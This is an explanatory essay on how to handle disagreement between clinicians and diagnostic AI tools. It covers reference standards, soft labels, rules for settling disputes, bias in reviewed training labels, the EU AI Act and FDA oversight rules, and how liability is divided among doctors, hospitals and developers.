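To count an AI tool's mistakes, someone has to know which diagnoses were right. A biopsy or the passage of time often settles that, but sometimes experts who have seen all the evidence still disagree. A clinician reviewing the AI's answer then has no agreed diagnosis to check it against.

### Why a case is hard

A reviewer's contribution depends on why the case is hard. Some cases are hard because information is missing. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave diagnostic questions from medical exams to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated language model. It answered 59.9% correctly with the full case, 51.3% without the test results and 38.0% without the history of symptoms. Reviewers can fill such gaps if they can ask the patient when the symptoms began or order the missing test, but not if they only read the same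 incomplete notes.

In other cases the information is complete but experts interpret it differently, as with the borderline bone marrow cell. Gitau argues that when two blood specialists disagree about such a cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. Another opinion won't settle what the cell is, but a reviewer can check whether counting the borderline cells the other way changes the diagnosis, as it does in the invented smear with 46 clear plasma cells and five borderline ones.

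A patient may also be unlike those in the training data. Gitau warns that a classifier can do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the plasmablastic variants, which are most common in aggressive disease. A reviewer who hasn't seen many of these variants should pass the case to a colleague who has, since that colleague may find it easy.

Finally, a decision can depend on a value judgement. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends full-dose blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The clot on the scan is not in dispute. The recommendations differ in whether they give more weight to the danger of the clot or of another bleed. A more accurate scan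 reader wouldn't settle that, but Dr. Parker can ask which risk the patient fears more.

This example concerns treatment, but a diagnostic label can depend on values in the same way if calling a nodule "suspicious" commits the patient to a biopsy. A case can also be hard for several reasons at once. For example, Dr. Parker has seen that the patient looks stable, which is information the AI doesn't have. The confidence scores that many systems use to refer cases don't distinguish these reasons, so the reviewer has to work out which ones apply.

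### How researchers decide which answer is correct

Researchers usually build a reference standard from biopsies, follow-up, a vote or a panel discussion.

A biopsy provides evidence that the scan doesn't contain, although pathologists can disagree about tissue too. The bigger problem is that patients usually have an invasive test only if someone suspects disease. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, clinicians described finding coronary artery disease on heart scans that the AI had rated as normal or low risk. They followed their own reading, and the patients had further tests and treatment, including bypass surgery in one case. If clinicians also follow their own reading when they consider a scan normal and the AI disagrees, the patient goes home without further tests. A hospital's records would then contain much more proof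 of disease missed by the AI than of disease missed by clinicians.

Follow-up avoids part of this problem, because untreated disease often becomes apparent eventually. But treatment can prevent that. If Dr. Parker's patient takes blood thinners and stays well, nobody will know whether the clot would have caused harm.

In a majority vote, several experts label each case separately and researchers keep the most common label. In a panel discussion, the experts talk until they agree, so one member can point out something the others missed, but a confident member can also sway the rest. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the meetings where cancer specialists plan treatment, warns that these panels are an imperfect standard because time pressure, cognitive biases and institutional preferences affect their decisions. Some panels rejected guideline-compliant AI advice because of a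 patient's other illnesses or preferences, which nobody had given to the AI. If researchers score the AI against such a panel, its score drops because it lacked information the panel had.

### Five readers, two scores

Suppose five radiologists examine an ultrasound image of a thyroid nodule. Three call it suspicious and two call it benign. A majority vote labels the nodule "suspicious". Recording the split instead gives a *soft label* of 60% suspicious and 40% benign.

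A tool that answers only "suspicious" gets full marks under the majority vote. Under the soft label it scores 0.6, because it agrees with three of the five readers, and this is the highest score a one-word answer could get. "Benign" scores zero under the majority vote and 0.4 under the soft label.

Many tools give a probability, which researchers can score by its squared distance from the label. Lower scores are better.

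| AI's probability of "suspicious" | Verdict under majority vote | Squared error, majority label | Squared error, 60/40 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| 60% | Right | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% | Wrong | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Under the majority label, the tool scores better for being almost certain about a nodule on which the experts disagreed. Under the soft label, the 40% answer scores better than the 95% answer, even though it is wrong according to the majority vote.

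The majority label also depends on which radiologists are chosen. If 60% of all radiologists would call this nodule suspicious, a different five chosen at random would have a majority for "benign" about 32% of the time, and the same output from the tool would then be graded differently.

Soft labels only describe opinions. Three votes out of five for cancer don't mean that the nodule has a 60% chance of being cancer. If a biopsy finds cancer, the two radiologists who called the nodule benign were wrong, and researchers should score the tool against the biopsy. Soft labels are most useful when no such test exists. Gitau suggests that anyone publishing a dataset should at least report how often its labellers agreed.

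### When one objection is enough

*Green Shielding* gives a quantitative example of how much the handling of disagreement matters. Li and colleagues collected 2,697 questions that patients had typed to an online medical service. Three language models proposed diagnoses for each question, and the researchers kept those that at least two models gave. This produced three lists per question: plausible diagnoses, highly likely ones, and ones too dangerous to miss. Two clinicians then independently edited the lists for 50 questions.

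| Problem with the list | Both clinicians objected | At least one objected |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: wrong diagnosis included | 6% | 46% |
| Plausible: diagnosis missing | 18% | 66% |
| Highly likely: wrong diagnosis included | 8% | 20% |
| Highly likely: diagnosis missing | 4% | 40% |
| Too dangerous to miss: wrong diagnosis included | 2% | 16% |
| Too dangerous to miss: diagnosis missing | 20% | 56% |

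These errors are in the answer key before anyone uses it to score a tool. Both columns cover the same lists, but the share of plausible lists with a wrong diagnosis rises from 6% to 46% when one objection is enough to count a diagnosis as wrong. Li and colleagues attribute much of the increase to vague questions, which force even experts to guess.

The low figures in the first column, which they also take as support for their lists, are less reassuring than they look. On average, each clinician found a wrong diagnosis in about 26% of the plausible lists. Two people who each picked 26% of the lists at random would both pick about 7% of them, so the clinicians' overlap of 6% shows hardly any agreement. In nine of the 50 questions, both clinicians thought the plausible list was missing a diagnosis, but by the researchers' count they never added the same one.

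An answer key can also affect who appears to do better. The physicians who originally answered the patients named about two diagnoses each and covered 41% of the diagnoses listed as highly likely. Five language models covered between 64% and 74%. But language models had written the key, and the scoring favours long lists, whereas doctors often name only the leading possibilities.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

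A hospital can't wait for a perfect reference standard before treating a patient. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) show how much the hospital's interim rule matters. They analysed 854 patients from a trial of EchoGo Pro, software that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The cardiologist and the software agreed in 512 cases and disagreed in 113. The software rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality, though cardiologists gave a definite reading for all but three.

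The cardiologists found disease in 153 patients (17.9%). Accepting a positive result from either party would have raised the number to 189 (22.1%), while requiring a positive result from both would have lowered it to 38 (4.5%).

The agreement rate makes the software look better than it should, because 474 of the 512 agreements were about patients without disease. When the software and the cardiologists both gave a definite reading and at least one was positive, they agreed only a quarter of the time. They may have disagreed partly because they were assessing different things. The cardiologists looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall under stress, while the software estimated the risk that an artery had narrowed by at least 70%, so both could have been right in some disagreements.

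According to Pozzi and colleagues, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed that a physician should seek another physician's opinion whenever the AI contradicts her diagnosis. To illustrate the possible benefit, suppose a clinician and an AI each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and a second clinician is right in 80% of the cases on which the first two disagree.

| | Errors unrelated | Half of errors shared |
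|---|---|---|
| Cases needing a second clinician | 180 | 100 |
| Disputed cases still wrong | 36 | 20 |
| Cases both got wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Total errors left | 46 | 70 |

In both columns, the rule results in fewer errors than the first clinician's 100, but it can't catch errors that she and the AI share. If seeing the AI's answer makes her more likely to repeat its mistakes, fewer cases get a second opinion and more errors remain. The second clinician also helps less if she sees the earlier answers before forming her own view.

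A second clinician can add to the disagreement by proposing a third diagnosis, but an arbitrator has the authority to settle it. The third opinion available in English double reading is one example of arbitration. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also considers arbitration by an algorithm, which would be quick and consistent but could overlook the patient's circumstances. It describes review by a second physician as better at taking these into account but resource-intensive.

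Disputed cases can go to a consensus meeting. In PRAIM, only about half of the AI alerts that radiologists accepted led to a recall, presumably because the consensus conferences dismissed the rest. This doesn't show how well the meetings filter cases, because some of the women not recalled may have had cancer. The meetings also need several people to be free at once, which is easier to arrange in screening than in an emergency department.

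In Mahdavi and colleagues' survey of 61 UK cardiologists, the typical response to a conflict with an AI was to order more tests, look at the data again or ask a colleague. A new test can add information that neither the cardiologist nor the AI had, but it takes time and can carry risks, as with angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries. In the EchoGo data, testing whenever either the clinician or the AI was positive would have added 36 patients to those tested, and the agreement figures can't show how many of them had the disease.

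A doctor can also gather evidence by watchful waiting, for example by repeating a scan later to see whether a nodule has grown. This suits slow diseases, but a patient with a dangerous clot could die in the meantime.

Patients may resist waiting if they know the AI advised against it. Madanay's *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* reports an experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a lung scan. In one version, the radiologist measured a nodule at 7 mm, put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and advised another scan in six months. The AI measured 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and advised immediate further imaging. Participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.57 when the radiologist gave the same advice without an AI.

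When the radiologist wanted more testing than the AI did, agreement didn't fall. The participants weren't real patients, and the half-point drop was modest, but it could still push radiologists towards tests they consider unnecessary, especially if they also fear being sued.

### Fixed rules about who wins

A simpler approach is to decide in advance whose diagnosis counts, for example by always favouring the clinician, who can examine the patient. Several cardiologists and patients interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* wanted clinicians to check the AI's results and overrule them when necessary. The study also warns of confirmation bias, in which doctors trust their own judgement too readily, and found signs of it among the cardiologists.

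The rival rule favours whichever party is more accurate. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* allows a rough comparison of doctors and an AI. Doctors assessed ear images before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

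In these disagreements, the doctor's first answer was right in fewer than one in ten cases, while the doctor's final answer was right in 83%. The AI's answer was right in 76% to 90%, depending on how often it was right in the 71 cases where doctors rejected its advice and ended up wrong.

The first rule clearly does worse here, but the doctors had only images, so they couldn't use what they might have learned from a patient. Whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate also depends on the doctor. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final answer was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

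The second rule is also harder to apply when experts dispute the correct diagnosis, because accuracy means agreement with a reference standard. If experts set that standard by a three-to-two vote, the "more accurate" party may only be the one that agrees more often with those particular experts.

### Treating disagreement as information

Pozzi and colleagues reject both rules, and also the rule of always asking a second doctor. They argue that all three treat disagreement as a contest that somebody has to win. Under the definition they use, accepting someone as an authority gives you a reason to disregard other evidence. They think neither the doctor nor the AI deserves that status, because each has information that the other lacks.

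One proposal is that the doctor should ask why she and the AI disagree. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different values. Depending on the answer, she could repeat a test, revise her estimate of how severe the disease is, or talk to the patient about risks. Dr. Parker, for example, might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed at first.

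Their argument also applies when a doctor and an AI agree. The two can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues, following Rosenbacke and colleagues, call this "false confirmation". The 10 or 50 shared errors in the table above are such cases, and they never reach a second clinician.

The compromise in their example is less convincing. If the clot is harmless, even a short course of drugs exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, and if it is dangerous, the course may be too short. Falling between the other two proposals doesn't make the short course safer, so Dr. Parker would need a medical reason to choose it.

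Pozzi and colleagues also advise against any standard procedure for all disagreements, because the causes vary so much. This seems too strong. A hospital could require staff to recheck the evidence and tell them whom to call, without deciding in advance which side is right. Staff need some guidance because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, ethical and legal guidelines that let clinicians overrule an AI "when necessary" don't specify when that is.

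Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* leaves open which disagreements need resolving. It describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and suggests an outpatient appointment, while the AI advises immediate admission. Somebody has to decide that day, but the physician can act on the AI's warning without believing it. If the warning raises her estimate of the chance of a heart problem from 2% to 10%, admission may be worthwhile even though she still thinks the cause is probably the gut.

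*Computer Says*, an editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma in the journal that published the Pozzi paper, likewise favours treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. Jongsma co-wrote both, so this isn't independent support. The editorial warns that an AI can also mislead doctors by sounding cautious when the evidence is very strong. Disagreement is informative only if the AI is competent, because a poor tool will disagree with doctors about easy cases.

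### When reviewed answers become training data

Reviewers' corrections can help improve a tool, and Gitau recommends reporting error patterns to its developers. But developers could mistakenly treat every reviewed answer as correct, including those a reviewer accepted because the AI influenced her.

Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong. Reviewers see its answers first, correct 40 of the errors and accept the other 60. If they change none of the correct answers, the reviewed labels contain 60 errors, all from the AI.

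The AI disagrees with these labels on only 40 scans, so it looks 96% accurate, though its true accuracy is 90%. If reviewers became more trusting and corrected only ten errors, it would look 99% accurate. Retraining on the labels would teach the next version to repeat the mistakes reviewers accepted, and testing it on similar labels would count those mistakes as correct. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training, but these all push the model towards its previous answers.

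*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in treatment decisions, offers some indirect support. Clinicians often became more confident when the AI agreed with their plan, and some who didn't yet have a plan adopted the AI's. The study didn't measure errors in training labels.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording whether a clinician answered before or after seeing the AI's answer, and by not counting a quick acceptance of that answer as an independent label. They can also use *blinded re-reading*, in which another clinician reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer or the first clinician's decision.

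The re-reading has to include some of the 960 scans on which the AI and the reviewer agreed, because all 60 remaining errors are among them. A random sample of 160 of these scans would contain about ten errors. A re-reader who is right 90% of the time would catch about nine, but would also dispute about 15 correct labels. Someone then has to settle about 24 disagreements, perhaps with more readers or another test. Re-readers who use the same tool every day may also have come to make the same mistakes, so it would be better to include some who don't use it.

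Follow-up outcomes don't depend on anyone's reading of the original scan, so they can reveal errors that the AI and every reader share. But they arrive late, and they are biased because hospitals tend to investigate the patients whom clinicians already suspect are ill. A hospital could reduce this bias by also checking later records for a random sample of patients whose scans everyone called normal, since it couldn't justify giving them all an invasive test.

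Neither check can correct a label that reflects a value judgement. If Dr. Parker's patient chooses monitoring because they fear bleeding, no later outcome can show that the choice was wrong for that patient. The hospital should record the reason along with the decision, because if a developer trains the next version on the decision alone, it might recommend monitoring to patients who fear the clot more than bleeding.

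## Who has the final say, and who is liable

If Dr. Parker's patient chooses monitoring and dies from the clot, a court or medical regulator may ask why Dr. Parker didn't follow the AI. The official rules on human oversight give her little protection because they mostly govern how manufacturers design their products.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 14, the Act's current rule on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Anyone a hospital assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

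None of this means a clinician must review every case. Article 14 requires human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. For other systems, the oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so supervising the system as a whole can be enough. A hospital that let Vara's AI report some mammograms without a clinician reading them would not automatically break this rule, but it would probably need a way for staff to reopen those cases and reverse the results.

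Article 14 requires little to address automation bias. A manufacturer could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual, although physicians trained in AI literacy have still followed wrong advice. The article also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The rule doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to apply to most of them on 2 August 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved that date to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The date may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, according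 to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament still has to vote and then negotiate with the member states, so Article 14 may never apply to diagnostic tools in its present form.

In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. A briefing by the law firm Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), lists the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention,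 diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that reads thyroid ultrasounds is therefore a device, even if an endocrinologist carefully checks its results. A program that suggests diagnoses from typed notes might be exempt from regulation if it shows its reasoning well enough. Either way, the FDA regulates the product, not the doctor. The fourth condition requires the developer to make review possible, but doesn't require anyone to do it.

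The FDA has also relaxed its interpretation of how many recommendations exempt software should offer. According to Cooley, the 2022 guidance called for more than one. FDA slides on the 2026 guidance describe a policy of not enforcing the device rules when software gives a single clinically appropriate output. This may spare doctors some pointless alternatives, but it also leaves them with less to compare the answer with.

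The FDA still treats software as a device if clinicians must respond to its output within about 24 hours, partly because it worries about automation bias when time is short. Cooley, which advises companies on FDA rules, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with only one aerospace article from 2004. That citation is weak, but later experiments on clinicians provide better evidence for the concern. Cooley's briefing covers the 6 January 2026 version of the guidance, which the FDA replaced on 29 January.

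Unsupervised diagnosis by AI is legal in the United States for some narrow tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. However, *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan et al., 2026) points out that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices acknowledges a range of decision-making roles but assumes that a person will interpret the output and make the clinical decision.

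The World Health Organization comes closest to asking for review of every case, since it recommends that clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) likewise cites WHO as endorsing decision support over systems that replace a clinician. But WHO's guidance isn't binding, and its principle that humans should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions is open to interpretation. For example, radiologists who supervise an AI that clears mammograms could say they control the system, but it would be hard to say they control each decision.

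### Blame for following and blame for overriding

None of these rules determines who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. UK courts use the *Bolam test* to decide whether a doctor was negligent. They consider whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. Either side can now use the AI's output as evidence.

A lawyer can challenge an endocrinologist for overriding a correct AI flag, or for following a wrong one instead of using her own judgement. Lawton and colleagues think a clinician who overrides an AI is in a particularly difficult position, because the burden of justifying the decision falls on her. They cite a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer in which mock jurors considered it more reasonable to accept even a non-standard AI recommendation than to reject it. The finding is a better guide to American courts than to English ones, where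 judges normally decide negligence cases without a jury.

This could affect patients, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the endocrinologist thinks a flag has a 40% chance of being right, and that a mistake in either direction would harm the patient equally. She should override it. But if she expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding as for wrongly following, her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrides and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows. To minimize her expected blame, she would override only if she thought the flag had less than a 25% chance of being right. Whenever she puts that chance between 25% and 50%, overriding is better for the patient but following is safer for her.

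Doctors call this *defensive medicine*, which means choosing tests or treatments to protect themselves from blame. It differs from automation bias because the endocrinologist in this example follows the AI even though she thinks it is probably wrong, so training her to spot errors wouldn't help.

### What clinicians expect

Lawton and colleagues found signs of such pressure in Shared CAIRE, a study of how AI tools affect the clinicians who use them. NHS doctors held mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. The researchers compared six arrangements, ranging from no AI to a chatbot that had supposedly already interviewed the patient. The AI was a mock-up, and each doctor tried three of the six arrangements. These were treatment decisions, so the study bears on diagnosis only indirectly.

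When the researchers asked who would be liable if a patient came to harm, the doctors expected to be liable whatever the AI had recommended, and the patients' representatives agreed. Lawton and colleagues think both groups were right about current UK law. Doctors in general seem less sure. In an Alan Turing Institute survey that Lawton and colleagues cite, only 30% clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made with AI.

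In that survey, 54% of doctors said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. The mock consultations suggest that this is harder in practice. Several doctors who disagreed with the tool began to doubt themselves, and one felt under pressure to start insulin instead of continuing with lifestyle changes. Another asked whether it was worth risking a medical registration on the tool's statistics. An NHS hospital usually pays compensation for its employees' negligence, so a hospital doctor's licence and reputation are probably at greater risk than her savings.

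These are the impressions of a small group in an unfamiliar situation, and they can't show how often doctors would give way in practice. The MPS Foundation, the Medical Protection Society's research charity, funded the work, and the society has an interest in who bears liability.

### The moral crumple zone

In their BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The idea comes from engineering and appeals to regulators because it seems to make new tools safe without delaying them. But it works only if clinicians can catch errors in complex software they can't inspect while also looking after patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people with no time or attention to spare. Clinicians remain responsible for the system's safety even if they miss its errors.

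The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. Lawton and colleagues use a similar term, *liability sink*, for a person who absorbs legal liability in particular. A doctor can be one without being the other. For example, if a hospital pays to settle a claim and newspapers blame the radiologist, the radiologist is a moral crumple zone but not a liability sink.

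The BMJ argument about what clinicians can't do is strong, and the evidence on reviewers' errors supports it. But responsibility may not have shifted in every sense. Developers of regulated devices still have a legal duty to show that their products are safe, and doctors were liable for misreading scans long before AI. The review step does let developers answer doubts about their products by saying that a doctor checks every result.

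Doctors already rely on many results they can't check. An endocrinologist who receives a thyroid hormone level from the laboratory doesn't repeat the measurement. If the analyser is faulty, people generally hold the laboratory or the manufacturer responsible, unless the number was so odd that she should have queried it. The laboratory runs its own quality checks rather than relying on her as the failsafe. Hospitals could treat a thyroid AI similarly, making the developer and the hospital responsible for its accuracy and the endocrinologist responsible for how she uses the result. The comparison is imperfect because she can look at the ultrasound image herself but can't see hormones in a blood sample.

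### Ways to share liability

Lawton and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI tools should give clinicians information but not recommendations. For instance, a tool could display the risk of a complication without advising a caesarean. Doctors in the study generally preferred this version. It leaves them less exposed to liability, since there is no explicit advice for a lawyer to quote.

This is harder to apply to diagnosis, where the information and the recommendation can be almost the same thing. "85% chance of cancer" is not a recommendation, but a doctor who sends the patient home will still have to explain her decision. One of the doctors who described disagreement as most unpleasant, and felt the tool had "exposed" a gap in their knowledge, was using the version without recommendations.

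Lawton and colleagues intend this restriction to last only until the UK reforms its product liability law. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation without having been careless. The UK's 1987 law implements a 1985 EU directive, and both are poorly suited to AI. The EU revised its directive in 2024 to deal with some of the problems, but after Brexit the changes don't apply in the UK. Lawton and colleagues would keep clinicians liable for their own part while adding liability for those who design, produce and deploy the system.

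One argument for dividing liability among developers, hospitals and clinicians is that each can fix different failures. If an AI misses a certain kind of tumour, its developer may be able to correct the fault everywhere with one update, whereas hundreds of radiologists would each have to notice it separately. A developer who never pays for missed tumours has less reason to write that update. By the same reasoning, hospitals should be liable for some failures and clinicians for others.

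| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model misses one type of tumour at every site | Developer |
| Accuracy drops on a new scanner that nobody tested | Hospital, and the developer if it gave no warning |
| The reviewer had two minutes for each case | Hospital |
| The reviewer ignored an earlier scan in the patient's file | Clinician |

Real cases will often fit several rows. A hurried radiologist may miss a tumour that the model also missed on an untested scanner, and a court would have to divide liability among three parties. To do so, it would need good records of what the tool displayed, when the radiologist saw it and how long she had.

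Making developers pay more could also lead them to lower the tool's threshold so that it flags nearly everything, which would protect them from lawsuits but leave clinicians with more false alarms to dismiss. Clinicians might check less carefully if they expected the developer to pay. Both risks are reasons to divide liability rather than shift all of it to developers.

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility for a bad outcome according to why the AI was uncertain. If the evidence supported more than one option, they would place responsibility mainly on the clinician who made the choice. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, they think the developer should answer for failing to establish the limits of the system's competence.

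This matches responsibility to knowledge, but it relies on the AI to identify the source of its own uncertainty. A tool that gives a wrong answer with high confidence reports no uncertainty of either kind. Developers would also have a financial reason to build systems that label hard cases as genuinely ambiguous, because that would shift liability to the clinician. An independent body would have to test whether the labels were accurate.

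### The Clinician's Veto survey

LaRocco and colleagues also asked 136 US clinicians with the authority to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, who they thought should be responsible when AI agents issue prescriptions without a clinician checking each one. The survey concerns prescribing, not diagnosis. Its background is a bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber, and a pilot in Utah in which an AI agent processes renewals for 192 drugs.

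Few respondents supported AI prescribing without sign-off. Support was at most 5% for new prescriptions or refills of high-risk drugs, and highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its calibrated confidence fell below a set threshold. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting that threshold.

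Respondents also rated two agents on patient safety compared with one that never passed cases on, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and the agent with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. Many respondents apparently thought an unreliable safeguard was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it.

Respondents wanted to see different things on screen depending on the reason for the referral. When the evidence supported several options, 71.0% wanted a summary of those options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the AI had too little data on similar patients, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. A diagnostic tool could follow the same pattern by listing the possible diagnoses for an ambiguous nodule and offering none for a scan unlike those in its training data.

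The part on liability described four cases in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction to the drug. In two of them, the agent acted alone and did not report its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one case and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

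On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was least certain where the agent reported low confidence and the clinician agreed anyway. But the average for individuals includes the patient, who received the lowest rating in every case, so it understates how much responsibility respondents assigned to the clinician. In the cases that the agent referred, the organisations do not appear to have ranked above the clinician.

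LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI discloses its uncertainty, but the evidence for this is slight. Respondents assigned clinicians 0.16 points more responsibility when the agent had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence, and the agent disclosed its confidence in both cases. The survey never compared an agent that disclosed its confidence with one that didn't while keeping the clinician's role the same. The difference does suggest that respondents blamed a colleague slightly more for approving a prescription after a low-confidence warning.

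Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system, and clinicians have a stake in who is blamed. One wrote that they would never want to use AI if clinicians were held responsible at all. Diagnosticians might answer differently, since a wrong prescription can harm a patient directly, whereas patients often have further tests between a wrong diagnosis and any treatment.

### Authority that does not rest on accuracy

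*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine in which Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend clinicians' authority for reasons other than catching errors. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records.

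Parsons and Rodman start their argument with the decisions that follow a diagnosis. Choosing tests, treatment and follow-up means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and there is no single correct choice. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Good care may therefore depart from standard guidance, and Parsons and Rodman think someone has to be accountable when it does. A doctor who will be held responsible for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. She may also expect to see the patient again, so she considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly.

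This gives clinicians a role in treatment and in decisions such as whether to biopsy a nodule, however accurate the software becomes. Their role in estimating the probability of cancer is less clear, because that probability doesn't depend on the patient's goals. A hospital could accept everything Parsons and Rodman say and still let software estimate the probability unsupervised.

They hold that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, signing a normal report as a formality, without opening the images, doesn't amount to accountability.

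Having a stake in the outcome can also distort a doctor's decision. Parsons and Rodman expect it to make doctors more careful on the patient's behalf, but the endocrinologist who follows a flag she doubts is also responding to the risk of blame. Whether accountability improves her judgement depends on what others will blame her for. A rule that protected well-reasoned overrides, even those that turned out badly, would bring her interests closer to the patient's.

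### When insisting on review does harm

Requiring a clinician to review every result can hurt patients when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, as in the situation Emanuel and his co-authors describe. It can also hurt patients when clinicians are in short supply, because they may wait a long time for a diagnosis or get none.

In a hypothetical region with a shortage of specialists, 10,000 people need a scan and 100 of them have the disease. The only specialist can read 4,000 scans a year. In the scans she reads, she finds 90% of cases and wrongly suspects disease in 5% of healthy people. The AI finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people.

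| Policy | Scans the specialist reads | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist must read every scan | 4,000 | 36 | 198 |
| The AI reads all scans alone | 0 | 80 | 990 |
| The AI reads all scans and the specialist checks its flags | 1,070 | 72 | About 50 |

The first policy finds the fewest cases because 6,000 people never get a result, even though it sounds safest. The third finds twice as many with about a quarter of the specialist's time, and it produces far fewer false alarms than the AI alone. These figures assume that the specialist's errors are unrelated to the AI's and that, under the first policy, she reads 4,000 scans chosen at random. If doctors could pick out the people at highest risk, she would find more than 36 cases.

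The third policy remains the better one unless the AI's sensitivity in this region falls below 40%. That could happen, because places with few specialists are often where patients and equipment differ most from those the developers used, and they may lack the staff to test the tool first. A shortage of specialists is therefore a good reason to use AI without full review, but it also makes local testing more important. Patients still need someone to complain to, and if no clinician has read a scan, the obvious parties to hold responsible are the health authority that chose this arrangement and the company that supplied the AI.

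The comparison also changes when a hospital has enough specialists to read all 10,000 scans. It would find 90 cases by reading them all, 18 more than under the third policy, so it couldn't defend leaving scans unread by pointing to shortages elsewhere.

### What patients should be told

Lawton and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide, with guidance from regulators and hospitals, whether to tell a patient that they used an AI tool. Doctors already use many risk calculators without mentioning them. Some clinicians in the study felt that bringing up the AI would interrupt the conversation or make them seem unsure of themselves. Others found mentioning it helpful, for example when the tool gave a risk estimate for that patient. One actor playing a patient didn't mind which tools the doctor used, since the result became the doctor's own advice.

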